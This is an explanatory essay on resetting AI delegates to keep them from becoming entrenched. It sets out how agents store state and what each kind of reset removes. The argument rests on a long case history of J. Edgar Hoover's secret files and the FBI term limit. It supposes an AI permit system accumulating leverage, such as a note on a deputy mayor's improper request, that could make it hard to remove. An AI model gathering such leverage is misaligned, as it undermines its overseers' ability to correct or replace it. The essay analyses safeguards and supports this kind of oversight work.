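# Resetting AI systems as a check on the entrenchment of long-serving officials

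## What a reset does to an AI system

Whoever runs an AI system can restore it from a saved copy, and the restored system holds nothing from after the date of the copy. A government cannot make an official forget in this way, even if it dismisses them, transfers them to another town or takes back their office keys.

Officials who stay in one post for decades can gather secrets, loyal colleagues and favours until nobody dares remove them, as J. Edgar Hoover did at the FBI. An official is *entrenched* when removing them has become too difficult or dangerous, even if the formal rules allow it. An *AI delegate*, meaning an AI system with authority to decide or act for a government or other body, might also become entrenched if it served long enough. Resetting it from time to time is one proposed safeguard.

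The human half of the contrast has some experimental support. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested whether judges could disregard information that the law told them to leave out. Mostly they could not. A litigant's demands from a settlement conference swayed them, as did a privileged conversation between lawyer and client, even when they had just ruled the information inadmissible. They did manage to ignore some information, such as the outcome of a police search when deciding whether the police had had probable cause for it. But a judge who disregards information in one ruling still knows it afterward.

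People routinely return computers to an earlier state. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), an essay by Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, lists the reboot and the undo button as features that protect the integrity of data, because a reboot "returns a computer to a known good state". *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that carry information from one task to the next, points out that artificial agents, unlike people, may be able to recover what they have forgotten. An operator with saved copies can return a system to an earlier state and later restore what it lost.

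### Where an AI delegate keeps its past

How much a reset removes depends on where traces of the system's past work are stored. Suppose that on 1 January a town hands its building permits to an AI delegate, a large language model with access to the permit office's software. It reads applications, writes to applicants about missing drawings, consults the fire service, drafts decisions and books inspections. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems, and this one is agentic. It could learn a good deal about the town, whereas a hand-coded benefits calculator applies rules that programmers wrote and learns nothing about claimants from a year of claims. By 31 December the permit system has dealt with 3,000 applications, and traces of them might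 be in any of four places.

The first is the model's *weights*, the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to any input. In the ordinary commercial arrangement, these do not change during use. In *Model IDs and versioning*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, Anthropic commits never to update the weights behind an existing model name; an updated version gets a new name. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic employee, said in 2024, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison republished, that tens of thousands of identical servers all load the same file from a "frozen pristine copy". So the permit system's weights contain nothing about the town. They are the same as on 1 January, and the model's other customers use them too. (The software around the weights can change, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally shifts a model's behaviour slightly.) The exception is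 *continual learning*, in which the operator lets a model's weights change from its experience while it is in use. If a town chose this, the weights would reflect the year's permits.

*Context* is the text available to a model during one session: its instructions, the documents it has opened, and its own work so far. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each new session starts with a fresh context by default, and when a session ends, "any state the agent built up is gone". At four in the afternoon on 31 December, the context holds one case, a garage on Mill Lane, and nothing from the sessions in March and June.

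With only weights and context, the system would not recognize a builder who applies every week. Operators therefore add *persistent memory*, records of past sessions that are stored outside the weights and given to the model later. In Anthropic's version, the memory is a collection of text documents that the agent reads and writes like any other files. By December the permit system has written about 600 notes. Most record mundane but useful details, such as that a certain architect always leaves out the drainage plan, or that the fire officer only answers before ten in the morning. But one note from June records that the deputy mayor asked the system to move a hotel application up the queue and keep the request out of the file. A human clerk who knew this would have *leverage* over the deputy mayor, the ability to make someone comply because one can harm them or withhold something they need.

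An AI system can store the same lesson in memory or in its weights, and the location determines how a reset can remove it. An administrator can delete a note about the drainage plan from memory, but there is no such entry to delete if continual learning has worked the lesson into the weights. Ding and colleagues found no method in the literature they surveyed that traces a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverses only that update. The practical remedy is to restore an earlier copy of all the weights, which also removes everything else the system has learned since that copy was made.

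The fourth place is the world outside the system. People have built houses under permits already issued. Builders have changed how they draw up plans to suit the new system. The clerk who used to run the permit desk has retired, and the town has not hired another. The deputy mayor still remembers June. *Outside influence* is whatever a system has changed in people, records, institutions or other systems. Ding and colleagues observe that such effects "often have no literal undo", because the agent does not own them.

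Permissions fit this scheme awkwardly. In January the system could only draft decisions for a human to sign. In May the town let it sign for small works itself, and in September it got a login to the property-tax database. These permissions are stored in the town's access-control software, not in the model, but an administrator can restore their January settings as easily as any file. Ding and colleagues count permissions and credentials as part of an agent's state because an old grant can shape what the agent does next, as an old memory can. Their approach is sensible, since a system that loses its notes but keeps its signing authority has not fully returned to its January state.

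### Kinds of reset

A *reset* returns an AI system to an earlier state by clearing its context, its memory, its later weight changes, or all three. A *rollback* is a reset that replaces the current weights with those of an earlier *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the system's state. The town has four options on 31 December, which differ greatly in how much they reset.

| What the town does | Context | Memory | Weights | Permissions | Outside world |
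|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the session | Goes | Stays | Stay | Stay | Stays |
| Wipes the memory | Stays until the session ends | Goes | Stay | Stay | Stays |
| Rolls back the weights | Goes when the model restarts | Stays | Return to the checkpoint | Stay | Stays |
| Restores everything | Goes | Returns to the saved copy | Return to the checkpoint | Return to the saved settings | Stays |

Ending the session after every case is so routine that people don't think of it as a safeguard. It removes the details of the garage on Mill Lane but leaves the note about the deputy mayor in place.

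Wiping the memory removes the note. The consumer version of Claude has a control for this, which Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* warns deletes everything permanently. The pause option in the same menu is easy to confuse with a wipe, but it keeps the memory and only stops Claude from using it until the user switches it back on. A milder option is to restore an earlier version of the memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that developers can roll back, with a log of which agent and session each entry came from. The town could restore the notes as they stood on 31 May, which would remove the deputy mayor's request but keep five months of knowledge about drainage plans.

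Rolling back the weights has an effect only if they have changed, so it does nothing for a town that buys access to a fixed model. If the town uses continual learning, a rollback is the only one of the three partial resets that affects what the model itself has learned.

Restoring everything is the kind of reset that matters most for entrenchment, and it closely resembles an established practice in computer security. The US standards agency NIST calls this practice non-persistence in its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Components start in a known state and run for a session or a set period, then stop and are replaced by fresh ones built from trusted sources such as read-only media or offline storage. NIST assumes that over a long enough period some attacks will succeed. A scheduled refresh deals with those attacks without anyone first having to find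 out whether one has happened, "something that may often be difficult to determine". In the permit office, the town can likewise restore the January copy of its delegate on the first of every month without suspecting it of anything, whereas removing a human official for cause requires somebody to make an accusation.

NIST also says resets should be frequent enough to stop an attack from spreading, but not so frequent that they make the system unstable.

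A full restore can bring back permissions that the town has since withdrawn. If the January settings let the delegate read planning-appeal files and the town ended that access in March, restoring the January copy would give the delegate access again. A restore can also lead a system to repeat actions it has already taken. Ding and colleagues describe agents that, after a restore, send requests slightly different from the ones they had already sent, so that outside systems treat them as new. The permit system might refund an applicant's fee in the morning, go back to the previous night's copy at noon, and refund the fee again.

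"Rollback" has a wider meaning in that literature than it does here. Ding and colleagues distinguish between reversing an agent's internal state, unwinding a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the world, such as a payment. They found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and mechanisms for undoing effects in the world were the rarest. No operation on the AI system can revoke the hotel's permit. The town would have to do that under planning law.

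### Shutdown, replacement and correction

People confuse three other measures with resets. Shutdown stops a system from running but leaves its weights and notes on disk. If the town switches the permit system on again in February, it resumes with the June note intact. Retirement by the manufacturer need not destroy a model either. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make old models available again.

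Replacement puts a new model in the post. The new model has different weights and may behave differently, so the town can no longer rely much on its tests of the old one. If the town connects the new model to the existing memory store, it starts work with all 600 notes, much as an incoming official might inherit a predecessor's private files. Replacement can therefore leave the accumulated knowledge in place, whereas a memory wipe removes that knowledge and keeps the same model.

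Correcting a single record is the smallest of these measures. NIST asks organisations to correct or delete personal information that is inaccurate or out of date, and Anthropic lets users edit or delete one remembered topic and keep the rest. Correction is the right tool if the permit system has recorded the wrong owner for a plot, but somebody has to know which record is wrong. A reset doesn't require that knowledge, though it discards good records along with bad ones.

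### The argument in five premises

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes a closely related case for resets, as a way to keep an institution staffed by advanced AI faithful to its original goals over very long periods. Its concern is *drift*, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or aims away from those it was approved with. It suggests that AI systems doing tasks that need little long-term context could be "frequently reset back to a well-tested state". For a high-stakes decision, the institution could start up a completely reset copy and tell it only what it needed to judge the matter. For tasks that need long context, the paper instead proposes supervision and frequent re-testing by other AI systems.

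Applied to entrenchment, the target is no longer only what the system aims at. It is also *informal power*, influence that comes from secrets, relationships, favours or dependence and not from the legal authority of the post. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Entrenchment grows with time in office.
2. What accumulates over that time sits in the office-holder.
3. A reset erases it.
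4. The restored state was sound. In practice this means a *vetted state*, a checkpoint that the responsible body tested and approved before it gave the system authority.
5. Those in charge can order the reset, and will.

If all five premises hold, an AI delegate that is reset regularly cannot become entrenched. Let P(t) be the informal power a delegate has built up t months after starting from its vetted state. By the first premise, P rises with t. Assuming for comparison that a human official builds up power at the same rate, one who serves thirty years reaches P(360). A delegate that goes back to the vetted state every T months returns to P(0) each time, so its informal power never exceeds P(T), however long it serves. With monthly resets, the maximum is P(1). The town could then keep the same permit system for thirty years with no term limit, and removing it in the last year would be no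 harder than in the first month.

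## How J. Edgar Hoover became hard to remove

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI, the main US federal agency for criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, from 1924 until he died in 1972. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Ten-Year Term for FBI Director* (1974) notes that the director was a bureau chief in the Justice Department whom the attorney general could remove at will. In 1968 Congress made the post a presidential appointment requiring Senate consent, but the change took effect only when Hoover left. Eight presidents, four from each party, kept him in the job.

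The committee wrote two years after Hoover's death, in support of a ten-year term for his successors. It feared that a director could gain so much power through long service that he became "politically unremovable", or entrenched. This can happen even if the director never threatens anybody, because a president who would lose votes by firing a popular director has a reason to keep him. But long service alone is not entrenchment, since presidents may keep an official for decades because they like his work. Telling the two apart requires a time when somebody in charge wanted the official gone, and there was no such time in most of Hoover's 48 years.

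Federal law required Hoover to retire at 70, an age he would reach on 1 January 1965. Eight months before that, Lyndon Johnson held a ceremony for him in the White House garden, and the Speaker of the House and the Senate minority leader attended. In *Remarks Honoring J. Edgar Hoover on His 40th Anniversary as Director* (1964), Johnson called him "a hero to millions of decent citizens" and recalled that the two had been neighbours for 19 years. Johnson's *Executive Order 11154* (1964) then exempted Hoover from retirement indefinitely, and Richard Nixon later issued his own waiver. In principle this made Hoover easier to remove, because a president could now end his career by withdrawing the exemption, but neither Johnson nor Nixon did so.

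### Secret files

Soon after taking over, Hoover began to keep an Official and Confidential File in his own office. The historian Athan Theoharis explains why in his introduction to Schipper's *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (1990), a guide to the surviving papers. Congress could subpoena documents in the Bureau's central records, and senior officials at the Justice Department or the White House could ask to see them. Outsiders did not know to ask for a document that had never been indexed, so Hoover could destroy it safely. At his death the file held 164 folders and about 17,700 pages, including derogatory material on Eleanor Roosevelt, the presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson, John F. Kennedy and the columnist Joseph Alsop, as well as records of illegal break-ins Hoover had authorised.

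The FBI gives a milder account in *J. Edgar Hoover's "Official & Confidential" Files* (2005). It says Hoover wanted papers at hand for briefings and wanted to protect cases and reputations from leaks. Some of the folders held book and film reviews. Only Hoover and his secretary, Helen Gandy, had access to the files.

The documents therefore show that Hoover kept damaging information about powerful people where only two people could reach it, but they do not by themselves show that he threatened anyone with it. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, discussed the effect of such files in *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*. Many members of Congress believed that the Bureau had information on each of them. They had good reason to, because the Bureau's Crime Records Division, which handled relations with Congress and the press,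 searched the files for information on every newly elected governor and member of Congress. The division's head testified that it used the results in "congressional liaison", which included "selling" hostile members on "liking the FBI". Andrew Young, a congressman at the time, testified that orientation for new House members included a warning about seven agencies with files on their private lives. In April 1971 Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, told the House that fear had kept its members silent about the FBI.

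Beverly Gage, a Yale historian who wrote the Hoover biography *G-Man* (2022), makes a related point in *The paradoxical life of J. Edgar Hoover, with Beverly Gage*, an interview with Kabaservice (2022). An official doesn't need damaging information about people if they think he might have it. Some of the power of Hoover's files therefore came from what people believed was in them, and a congressman could be just as cautious even if Hoover had nothing on him.

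### Favours for presidents

Hoover supplied presidents of both parties with political information, and the Church Committee found that these favours helped "entrench" the Bureau's position whichever party was in power. *Time* magazine reported in December 1975 that in 1940 Franklin Roosevelt's press secretary sent Hoover the names of 128 people who had sent telegrams criticising a presidential speech, and that the Bureau checked all of them against its files. For Johnson, a squad of 31 agents reported from the 1964 Democratic convention on Martin Luther King Jr.'s efforts to win seats for a largely black delegation from Mississippi. For Nixon, the Bureau tapped three journalists and fourteen officials to find the source of leaks, and passed on what it overheard about how senators meant to vote.

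Hoover also sent a good deal of information nobody had requested. Francis Biddle, one of Roosevelt's attorneys general, admitted in his memoirs that he had enjoyed Hoover's gossip about other members of the cabinet. An agent who had worked at the 1964 convention recalled hearing Cartha DeLoach, then Hoover's liaison with the White House, talk at length by phone with a presidential aide about Johnson's image. DeLoach then told the agents that the call might have sounded political but didn't do the Bureau any harm.

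A favour of this kind earns goodwill, but it also makes the president a party to something improper. In January 1967 Johnson's aide Marvin Watson asked for information on officials who had helped to investigate Bobby Baker, a former Johnson aide, and said that the president wanted no record of the request. DeLoach recorded it anyway. He explained that White House instructions ought to be on paper, which is a respectable principle, but the record left the Bureau with proof of what Johnson had asked for.

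Political favours do not fully explain why presidents kept Hoover in his post, because Harry Truman kept him without seeming to want any. When Truman's military aide showed him transcripts of wiretaps from the Roosevelt years, Truman said he had no time for "that foolishness". Hoover kept sending political memos to the White House, but *Time* found no evidence that Truman was interested in them.

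### Staff, and control of what the Bureau knew

Hoover kept his agents outside the civil service rules so that he could choose them himself, Gage told Kabaservice. He wanted conservative white men much like himself, and he drew many of his first senior officials from his own university and from Kappa Alpha, his Southern student fraternity. Clyde Tolson, second-in-command for most of Hoover's career, also went on holiday with him and ate nearly every meal with him. Gandy worked for Hoover for more than fifty years.

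Hoover's staff were loyal, and some were also afraid of him. In August 1963 the Bureau's Domestic Intelligence Division reported to Hoover that Communist efforts to exploit black Americans had been an "obvious failure". Hoover replied sharply. William Sullivan, the assistant director in charge, later told the Church Committee that the staff had understood they must change their ways or lose their jobs. They wrote a new memorandum telling Hoover he was correct and calling King the most dangerous black leader in the country from the standpoint of communism and national security. Sullivan also said that in such papers staff would write at length about Communist "efforts" to influence a movement and leave out whether the efforts had worked.

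The episode also relates to another source of Hoover's power, his command of the Bureau's information. In 1964 he told a House subcommittee that Communist influence on the civil rights movement was "vitally important". The committee remarked that only someone with access to the underlying information could have seen that the facts could be read quite differently. The government had assigned the subject to the FBI, so Hoover's superiors had little other information to check his claims against. The arrangement must have harmed Hoover's own judgment too, since his staff had learned to send him the conclusions he already held.

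Hoover's aides did not always obey him. He liked to order them to cut off newspapers that criticised him, and DeLoach testified that if he had followed those instructions to the letter, the Bureau would have been on speaking terms with hardly any newspaper in the country. In 1971 Sullivan turned against Hoover.

### Friends in Congress and the press, and a popular name

The head of the Crime Records Division kept a list of the Bureau's "press friends" in his desk. A senior figure at a national magazine, whom an internal memorandum called "our good friend", stopped one unfavourable article about the FBI, delayed another and kept an article by King out of print for a time. The Bureau also had a list, which grew to 332 names, of people its staff were not to contact. One was the mystery writer Rex Stout, who had written a novel the Bureau considered insulting. When a human rights council in Knoxville,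 Tennessee accused the FBI of racial discrimination in 1960, the Bureau looked up the council's board members and sent the attorney general derogatory personal allegations, some of them more than twenty years old. The Church Committee reported these episodes, relying on the Bureau's own memoranda and its officials' testimony.

Some of Hoover's allies in Congress controlled the Bureau's money. According to a former aide, Senator Carl Hayden always gave the Bureau more than it needed.

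The public admired him as well. In a Gallup poll in 1965, 84 percent of Americans gave the FBI a "highly favorable" rating, and 71 percent still did in 1970. Hoover was partly responsible for this popularity. The Crime Records Division supplied material for television programmes, reviewed scripts and ran the publicity for the "ten most wanted" list, and it needed Hoover's approval to help an author write a book about the Bureau. The FBI was also popular because many Americans agreed with Hoover about crime and communism, and because it caught bank robbers, kidnappers and spies.

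### When a president wanted him out

By the autumn of 1971 Nixon wanted Hoover to go but hesitated, and his recording system captured his reasons. The immediate problem was the logs from the wiretaps on journalists and officials. Sullivan, who had run the taps, had passed the logs to Robert Mardian, an assistant attorney general, before leaving the Bureau. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's transcript *Conversation No. 587-3* records Nixon discussing them on 8 October with John Mitchell, the attorney general, and John Ehrlichman, his domestic adviser. Ehrlichman thought Hoover felt insecure without a copy because the logs gave him "leverage" over Mitchell and the president. He added that the taps were illegal.

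At that point the administration believed it held all the FBI's copies of the logs, so they no longer kept Nixon from dismissing Hoover. Nixon still didn't want to fire him because he expected a public uproar, and said Hoover would have to leave of his own accord. He had already tried to persuade him to leave. Hoover had offered to resign if Nixon really thought his presence was harmful, but had also mentioned his support in Congress. Mitchell did not expect Hoover to attack the administration. Nixon mostly agreed, because he thought Hoover was too patriotic, but he also worried about a parting "blast".

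Nixon sounded more frightened on 25 October, in the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting in the Oval Office*. Hoover, he told Ehrlichman, might "pull down the temple with him, including me". But he kept returning to a political worry. The new law required the Senate to confirm Hoover's successor, and Nixon expected a terrible fight, with Hoover's people undermining whomever he nominated. He preferred to have Hoover announce that he would leave after the 1972 election. Hoover's former subordinate Sullivan, now out of the Bureau, worried Nixon too. Ehrlichman said that Sullivan knew about all the secret taps, and Nixon asked whether he would "rat on us". Ehrlichman replied that it depended on how they treated him. Sullivan therefore already had some of the leverage that Nixon feared in Hoover.

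Four years later Ehrlichman testified that Hoover "was not above blackmailing the President". He was answering a lawsuit over the wiretaps and had reason to make Hoover look bad, but the tapes show he was already worried about Hoover's leverage in 1971. Hoover was still director when he died, a little over six months after the second conversation.

### Support or intimidation

Gage argues in *G-Man* that legend exaggerates the importance of Hoover's blackmail. She accepts that he was skilled at intimidation, but thinks nobody could have lasted 48 years in office on intimidation alone. In her view, he stayed because many people, from presidents to ordinary voters, wanted him there and supported what he was doing. According to a 2022 summary of the book by the broadcaster KPBS, presidents, members of Congress and a significant part of the public understood much of what Hoover was doing and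 approved until nearly the end. Gage says in Bunk's *Pulitzer Histories* that Johnson knew about and supported the campaign of surveillance and harassment against King, even if he did not know every detail. In her account, Roosevelt and Johnson were skilled builders of the state and admired Hoover as another.

A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books goes further, reporting that Gage finds no evidence of blackmail behind Hoover's influence and that the politicians he served kept him because they depended on him. Gage herself was more careful when she told Kabaservice that the secret files were one source of Hoover's power among others, and that Nixon and Kennedy were both very nervous about them.

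The journalist Ronald Kessler, who had written an earlier book on the FBI, attacked her argument in The Washington Times (2022), quoting several people who had seen Hoover's methods up close. Sullivan had described messengers telling a senator, as if doing him a kindness, that the Bureau had happened to come across something about his daughter. Lawrence Heim, who had worked in the Crime Records Division, confirmed that the Bureau made such visits but said nobody had ever claimed to have been blackmailed. Kessler replies, fairly, that blackmail victims keep quiet, but this makes the lack of complaints poor evidence for either side.

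Sullivan had a grudge, since Hoover had forced him out. Kessler's best witness is Roy Elson, the aide to Senator Hayden, because he was describing his own experience. When Elson had doubts about extra money for a new FBI headquarters in the early 1960s, DeLoach hinted that the Bureau had information that could damage Elson's marriage. Elson suggested they take it to the senator together, and told DeLoach to bring the photographs if he had any. DeLoach said he had been joking. This is good evidence that a senior FBI official tried intimidation at least once for the Bureau's benefit, though in this case it failed.

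Kessler overstates his case when he writes that the surviving confidential files existed solely for blackmail. The index in Schipper also lists folders on war plans, Pearl Harbor and presidential authority for wiretaps. And trying to frighten a Senate aide over a building differs from using a threat to keep a president from dismissing Hoover. The sources that Gage and Kessler rely on describe presidents who feared what Hoover could do, but they contain no record of Hoover telling a president that firing him would lead to the release of damaging information.

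The two explanations probably cover different people and different years. Roosevelt and Johnson wanted to keep Hoover, so he had no need to frighten them. Fear mattered more with critics in Congress and with a president who had lost enthusiasm for him. Even for Nixon, fear was one consideration among several, and the expected uproar, the coming election and the confirmation fight might have been enough to keep Hoover in office without it. Gage seems right about most of Hoover's 48 years as director. Kessler's evidence helps explain why so few people in Washington objected.

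### After 2 May 1972

Hoover's death meant that no one had to dismiss him, so it is a fair test of where his power lay. On the morning of 2 May, Richard Kleindienst, then acting attorney general, telephoned an order to lock the director's offices. A staff memorandum by Kevin Tiernan on the House hearing of December 1975 shows that the order was not fully carried out. John Mohr, the FBI's head of administration, testified that he understood it to cover only Hoover's personal office. He locked that room and left the rest of the suite open, which *Time* reported was eight other rooms.

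Gandy separated the Official and Confidential File from what she called personal correspondence. She then destroyed the latter, as Hoover had told her to, with the approval of L. Patrick Gray, the new acting director. She testified that she had checked those papers first and found no official business in them.

Theoharis has good reasons to doubt that. In October and November 1971, while Nixon was discussing how to get rid of him, Hoover moved eight folders from the personal file to the official one. All eight concerned official matters. One described the procedure for concealing his approval of illegal break-ins, and another recorded an attempt to get help from a Supreme Court justice with a case before the court. Gandy thought he had moved at most one file. Hoover had also written, after a meeting with Mitchell, that he kept many of their memoranda in the personal file so that file clerks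 would not see them. Nobody can now establish what else was in it. *Time* reported that the most sensitive papers had gone by FBI truck to a club in West Virginia, where somebody burned them in the fireplace, but an internal FBI investigation found that no Bureau files had left the Justice Department building. The fireplace story remains a rumour, but Gandy herself testified that she destroyed the personal file.

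Hoover's death on 2 May ended his friendships with politicians and the danger that he would talk, but not the fear of his files. Mohr testified that Gray came to his office that same day and asked for the secret files, apparently worried about material that would embarrass the Nixon administration. Mohr told him there were none. The Official and Confidential File went to Mark Felt, another of Hoover's senior officials, who repeatedly tried and failed to get Gray to look at it. Felt already had about two cabinets of papers that Hoover had asked him to collect from the assistant directors a few months earlier, including a drawer he had never inventoried. Mohr had kept records of his own contacts outside the Bureau's files, and told the House subcommittee that any smart investigator would do the same.

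Some of the Bureau's habits outlasted Hoover too. In the year after he died, Felt approved burglaries at the homes of people connected with the Weather Underground, a violent radical group, and a jury convicted him for it in 1980. Former agents ran private security firms or became conservative activists, and police chiefs who had trained at the FBI's academy applied its methods in their own towns. Public admiration for the Bureau also outlasted Hoover, until disclosures in the following years eroded it. By late 1975, only 37 percent of Americans rated the FBI highly.

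### Robert Moses and the bond contracts

Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York's system of parks, bridges and expressways, held power for about as long as Hoover and never won an election. Robert Caro tells his story in *The Power Broker* (1974). Moses too had loyal engineers, admirers in the press and favours to hand out, in his case construction contracts, insurance commissions and bank deposits. Unlike Hoover, he also had a protection that courts would enforce.

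Robert Moses's power came from the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public corporation that borrowed money from investors and repaid it from tolls. Such a body was supposed to pay off its bonds, hand its bridges to the city and close. In the late 1930s Moses drafted changes to state law that let the authority issue new bonds, and so keep collecting tolls and building. The authority's powers became part of its contract with the bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so while any bonds were outstanding, neither the mayor nor the state legislature could take those powers back without the bondholders' consent.

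The contracts protected the authority and its money more than they protected Moses personally. But as chairman he controlled the toll revenue, so a mayor who wanted a bridge built had to go to him. His informal power proved weaker. For decades Moses had got his way by threatening to resign, but when he tried it on Governor Nelson Rockefeller in 1962, Rockefeller accepted, and Moses lost his state parks posts. He kept Triborough until 1968, when Rockefeller merged it into a new transport agency. Chase Manhattan, whose president was Rockefeller's brother, represented the bondholders and could have fought the merger in court, but it agreed to a settlement.

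Moses lived for another thirteen years with almost no influence, while the authority kept collecting tolls under its new parent. His successors were bound by the contracts he had left behind, wise or not, whereas a successor to Hoover could at least have thrown away the secret folders.

### Which sources of power lay in the man

| Source of power | Where it lay | What happened when he left |
|---|---|---|
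| Secrets he remembered | In Hoover | Ended |
| Friendships with politicians | In Hoover and his friends | Ended |
| Secret files | On paper in his office | Gandy destroyed one set; the Bureau kept the other |
| Belief that he had files | In other people | Outlived him |
| Political intelligence for presidents | In the Bureau's wiretaps, informers and records | The means stayed with the Bureau |
| Loyal subordinates | In other people, through ties to Hoover | Many stayed, with their own papers and habits |
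| Allies in Congress and the press | In other people, partly through friendship with Hoover | Ties to the Bureau could continue |
| Popularity | In the public | Lasted until the disclosures of the mid-1970s |
| Command of the Bureau's knowledge | In the central files, and in Hoover's control over what left them | The files stayed; his control ended |
| Bond terms (Moses) | In enforceable contracts | Outlived his chairmanship |

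The argument for resets assumes that what builds up over a long tenure lies in the office-holder. For Hoover that was mostly false, since only the first row of the table describes something that lay wholly in him.

Gray's year as acting director complicates this, because he inherited Hoover's staff and central files and had access to the surviving secret folders, yet he was not hard to remove. Nixon nominated him as permanent director, but the nomination failed, and Gray was out by the spring of 1973. He had none of Hoover's friendships or reputation, and he had not spent decades learning whom to flatter and whom to warn. Hoover's departure ended his entrenchment, but it left behind much that someone with enough time and skill could use.

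## Term limits and staff rotation in human institutions

The oldest remedy for entrenchment is to replace the official. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) traces this remedy to the ancient Greeks and Romans, who rotated their most important elective offices. Congress applied it to the FBI in 1976, four years after J. Edgar Hoover's death, by limiting each director to a single ten-year term.

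### The FBI director's ten-year term

The Senate Judiciary Committee said in October 1974 that a fixed term was meant to shield FBI directors from improper pressure by their superiors and to stop them from becoming too independent and unresponsive. The committee had recent examples of both dangers in Nixon, who had resigned that August, and Hoover. Gray, the acting director after Hoover, had given the White House daily briefings on the Bureau's Watergate investigation and destroyed relevant documents, according to Fordham Law News' *Why Did Congress Set a Ten-Year Term for the FBI Director?* (2017). The article, which excerpts a piece co-written by the law professor Andrew Kent, describes the term as both a ceiling and a floor because it limits both the director and the president.

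It is hard to choose a term length that keeps a director both from building up power and from depending on whoever can renew the term. A short term increases the dependence, while a long term gives the director more time to build up power.

One early proposal was to give the FBI director a four-year term with the possibility of reappointment. The committee conceded that this might be best if congressional oversight were the only purpose. But William Ruckelshaus, a former acting director, testified that a new director's policies need time to take hold and that agents need continuity. A director who wanted another four years would also have a reason to please the president. A seven-year term had the same flaw, because one president might make both the appointment and the reappointment. Ten years is longer than any two-term presidency, so directors could expect to serve under a president who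 had not chosen them. The committee hoped this would offset any loyalty to the president who had. Clarence Kelley, the director at the time, had first suggested nine years so that vacancies would less often coincide with a change of administration, but the committee pointed out that deaths and resignations would disrupt any such schedule.

The 1974 bill still allowed a second ten-year term. Ruckelshaus thought directors would behave more responsibly if they might have to face the Senate again. Others objected that twenty years was long enough for one man to centralise power, and that a director hoping for a second term might spend the last years of the first currying favour with the president or Congress. The committee also considered a second term of five years. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *A Bill to Extend the Term of the Incumbent Director* (2011), Senator Robert Byrd,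 the bill's sponsor, weighed these options and decided that ten years was enough. The 1976 law ruled out reappointment. Congress gave up the real check of a reconfirmation hearing to remove the temptation to campaign for the job.

A president can legally dismiss a director before the ten years are up. The committee called this power "formally unlimited" but expected the Senate to restrain it by refusing to confirm a successor unless the president had good grounds for the dismissal. The committee did not consider a new president's wish for his "own man" to be good grounds.

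| Director | In office | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Clarence Kelley | 1973–1978 | Retired |
| William Webster | 1978–1987 | Moved to head the CIA |
| William Sessions | 1987–1993 | Clinton dismissed him |
| Louis Freeh | 1993–2001 | Resigned |
| Robert Mueller | 2001–2013 | Reached the limit, after a two-year extension |
| James Comey | 2013–2017 | Trump dismissed him |
| Christopher Wray | 2017–2025 | Resigned before Trump returned to office |
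| Kash Patel | 2025– | Still in office in November 2026 |

The Senate has not restrained presidents as the committee expected. The Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* (2014) records that Bill Clinton dismissed Sessions after a Justice Department report on his conduct and nominated Freeh the next day, and that the Senate confirmed Freeh within three weeks. Sessions's case at least involved alleged misconduct. Donald Trump admitted he had the Bureau's Russia investigation in mind when he dismissed Comey, according to the Fordham excerpt, and the Senate still confirmed a successor that year.

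Wray had more than two years left in his term when Trump, newly re-elected, chose Patel to replace him. Wray resigned without waiting to be dismissed, telling his staff that leaving was the best way to avoid dragging the Bureau "deeper into the fray" (Fortune, 2024). Trump then nominated Patel "for a term of ten years" (Congressional Record), and Patel was still signing as director in *The new FBI* (2026), an article about the Bureau's technology.

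The ten-year term has therefore done little to protect FBI directors from early removal. Its effect as a limit on long tenure is harder to judge. None of these directors became entrenched, but the limit can't explain much of that, because most of them left before it could force them out. Only Mueller reached it, and Congress let him stay longer. The limit may have done some good in advance, since nobody in Washington had to plan for a director who might stay thirty years.

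### The exception for Robert Mueller

In May 2011 Barack Obama asked Congress to let Mueller stay at the FBI for two more years. He wanted continuity because the defence secretary was retiring, the head of the CIA was moving to replace him, and American forces had just killed Osama bin Laden, whose papers showed plans for attacks around the tenth anniversary of September 11. James Comey, a former deputy attorney general who would succeed Mueller two years later, testified in favour. He said there was never a great time to change directors, because "something is always lost in a transition", but that this was a potentially dangerous time.

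Murphy and German (2011), in *The 10-year Term Limit for FBI Directors*, a memorandum for the American Civil Liberties Union, urged Congress to thank Mueller and decline to extend his term. They argued that the longer one person runs such a powerful agency, the harder it is for that person to stay objective and for overseers to keep control. They also thought new leadership would be a chance to re-examine what the Bureau was doing. They objected because of the time in office and the powers of the post, which had grown since 2001, whether or not Mueller had done what Hoover did.

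The first version of the bill extended Mueller's term. Some people doubted that Congress could keep an officer in place without a new appointment, so Senator Tom Coburn proposed letting the president nominate Mueller again, for two years only. Congress adopted his proposal. Obama signed the law on 26 July and nominated Mueller the same day, and the Senate confirmed him 100 to 0 the next day.

Johnson and Nixon each needed only a signature to keep Hoover past retirement age. To keep Mueller, Obama needed an act of Congress and a Senate vote, and he got a fixed two years instead of an indefinite exemption. That was an improvement, but Congress still set the term limit aside the first time it would have forced a director out. The Judiciary Committee said the extension set no precedent, but an agency that deals with terrorism and espionage can nearly always argue that this is a bad time to change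 its leader.

### Evidence that time in post matters

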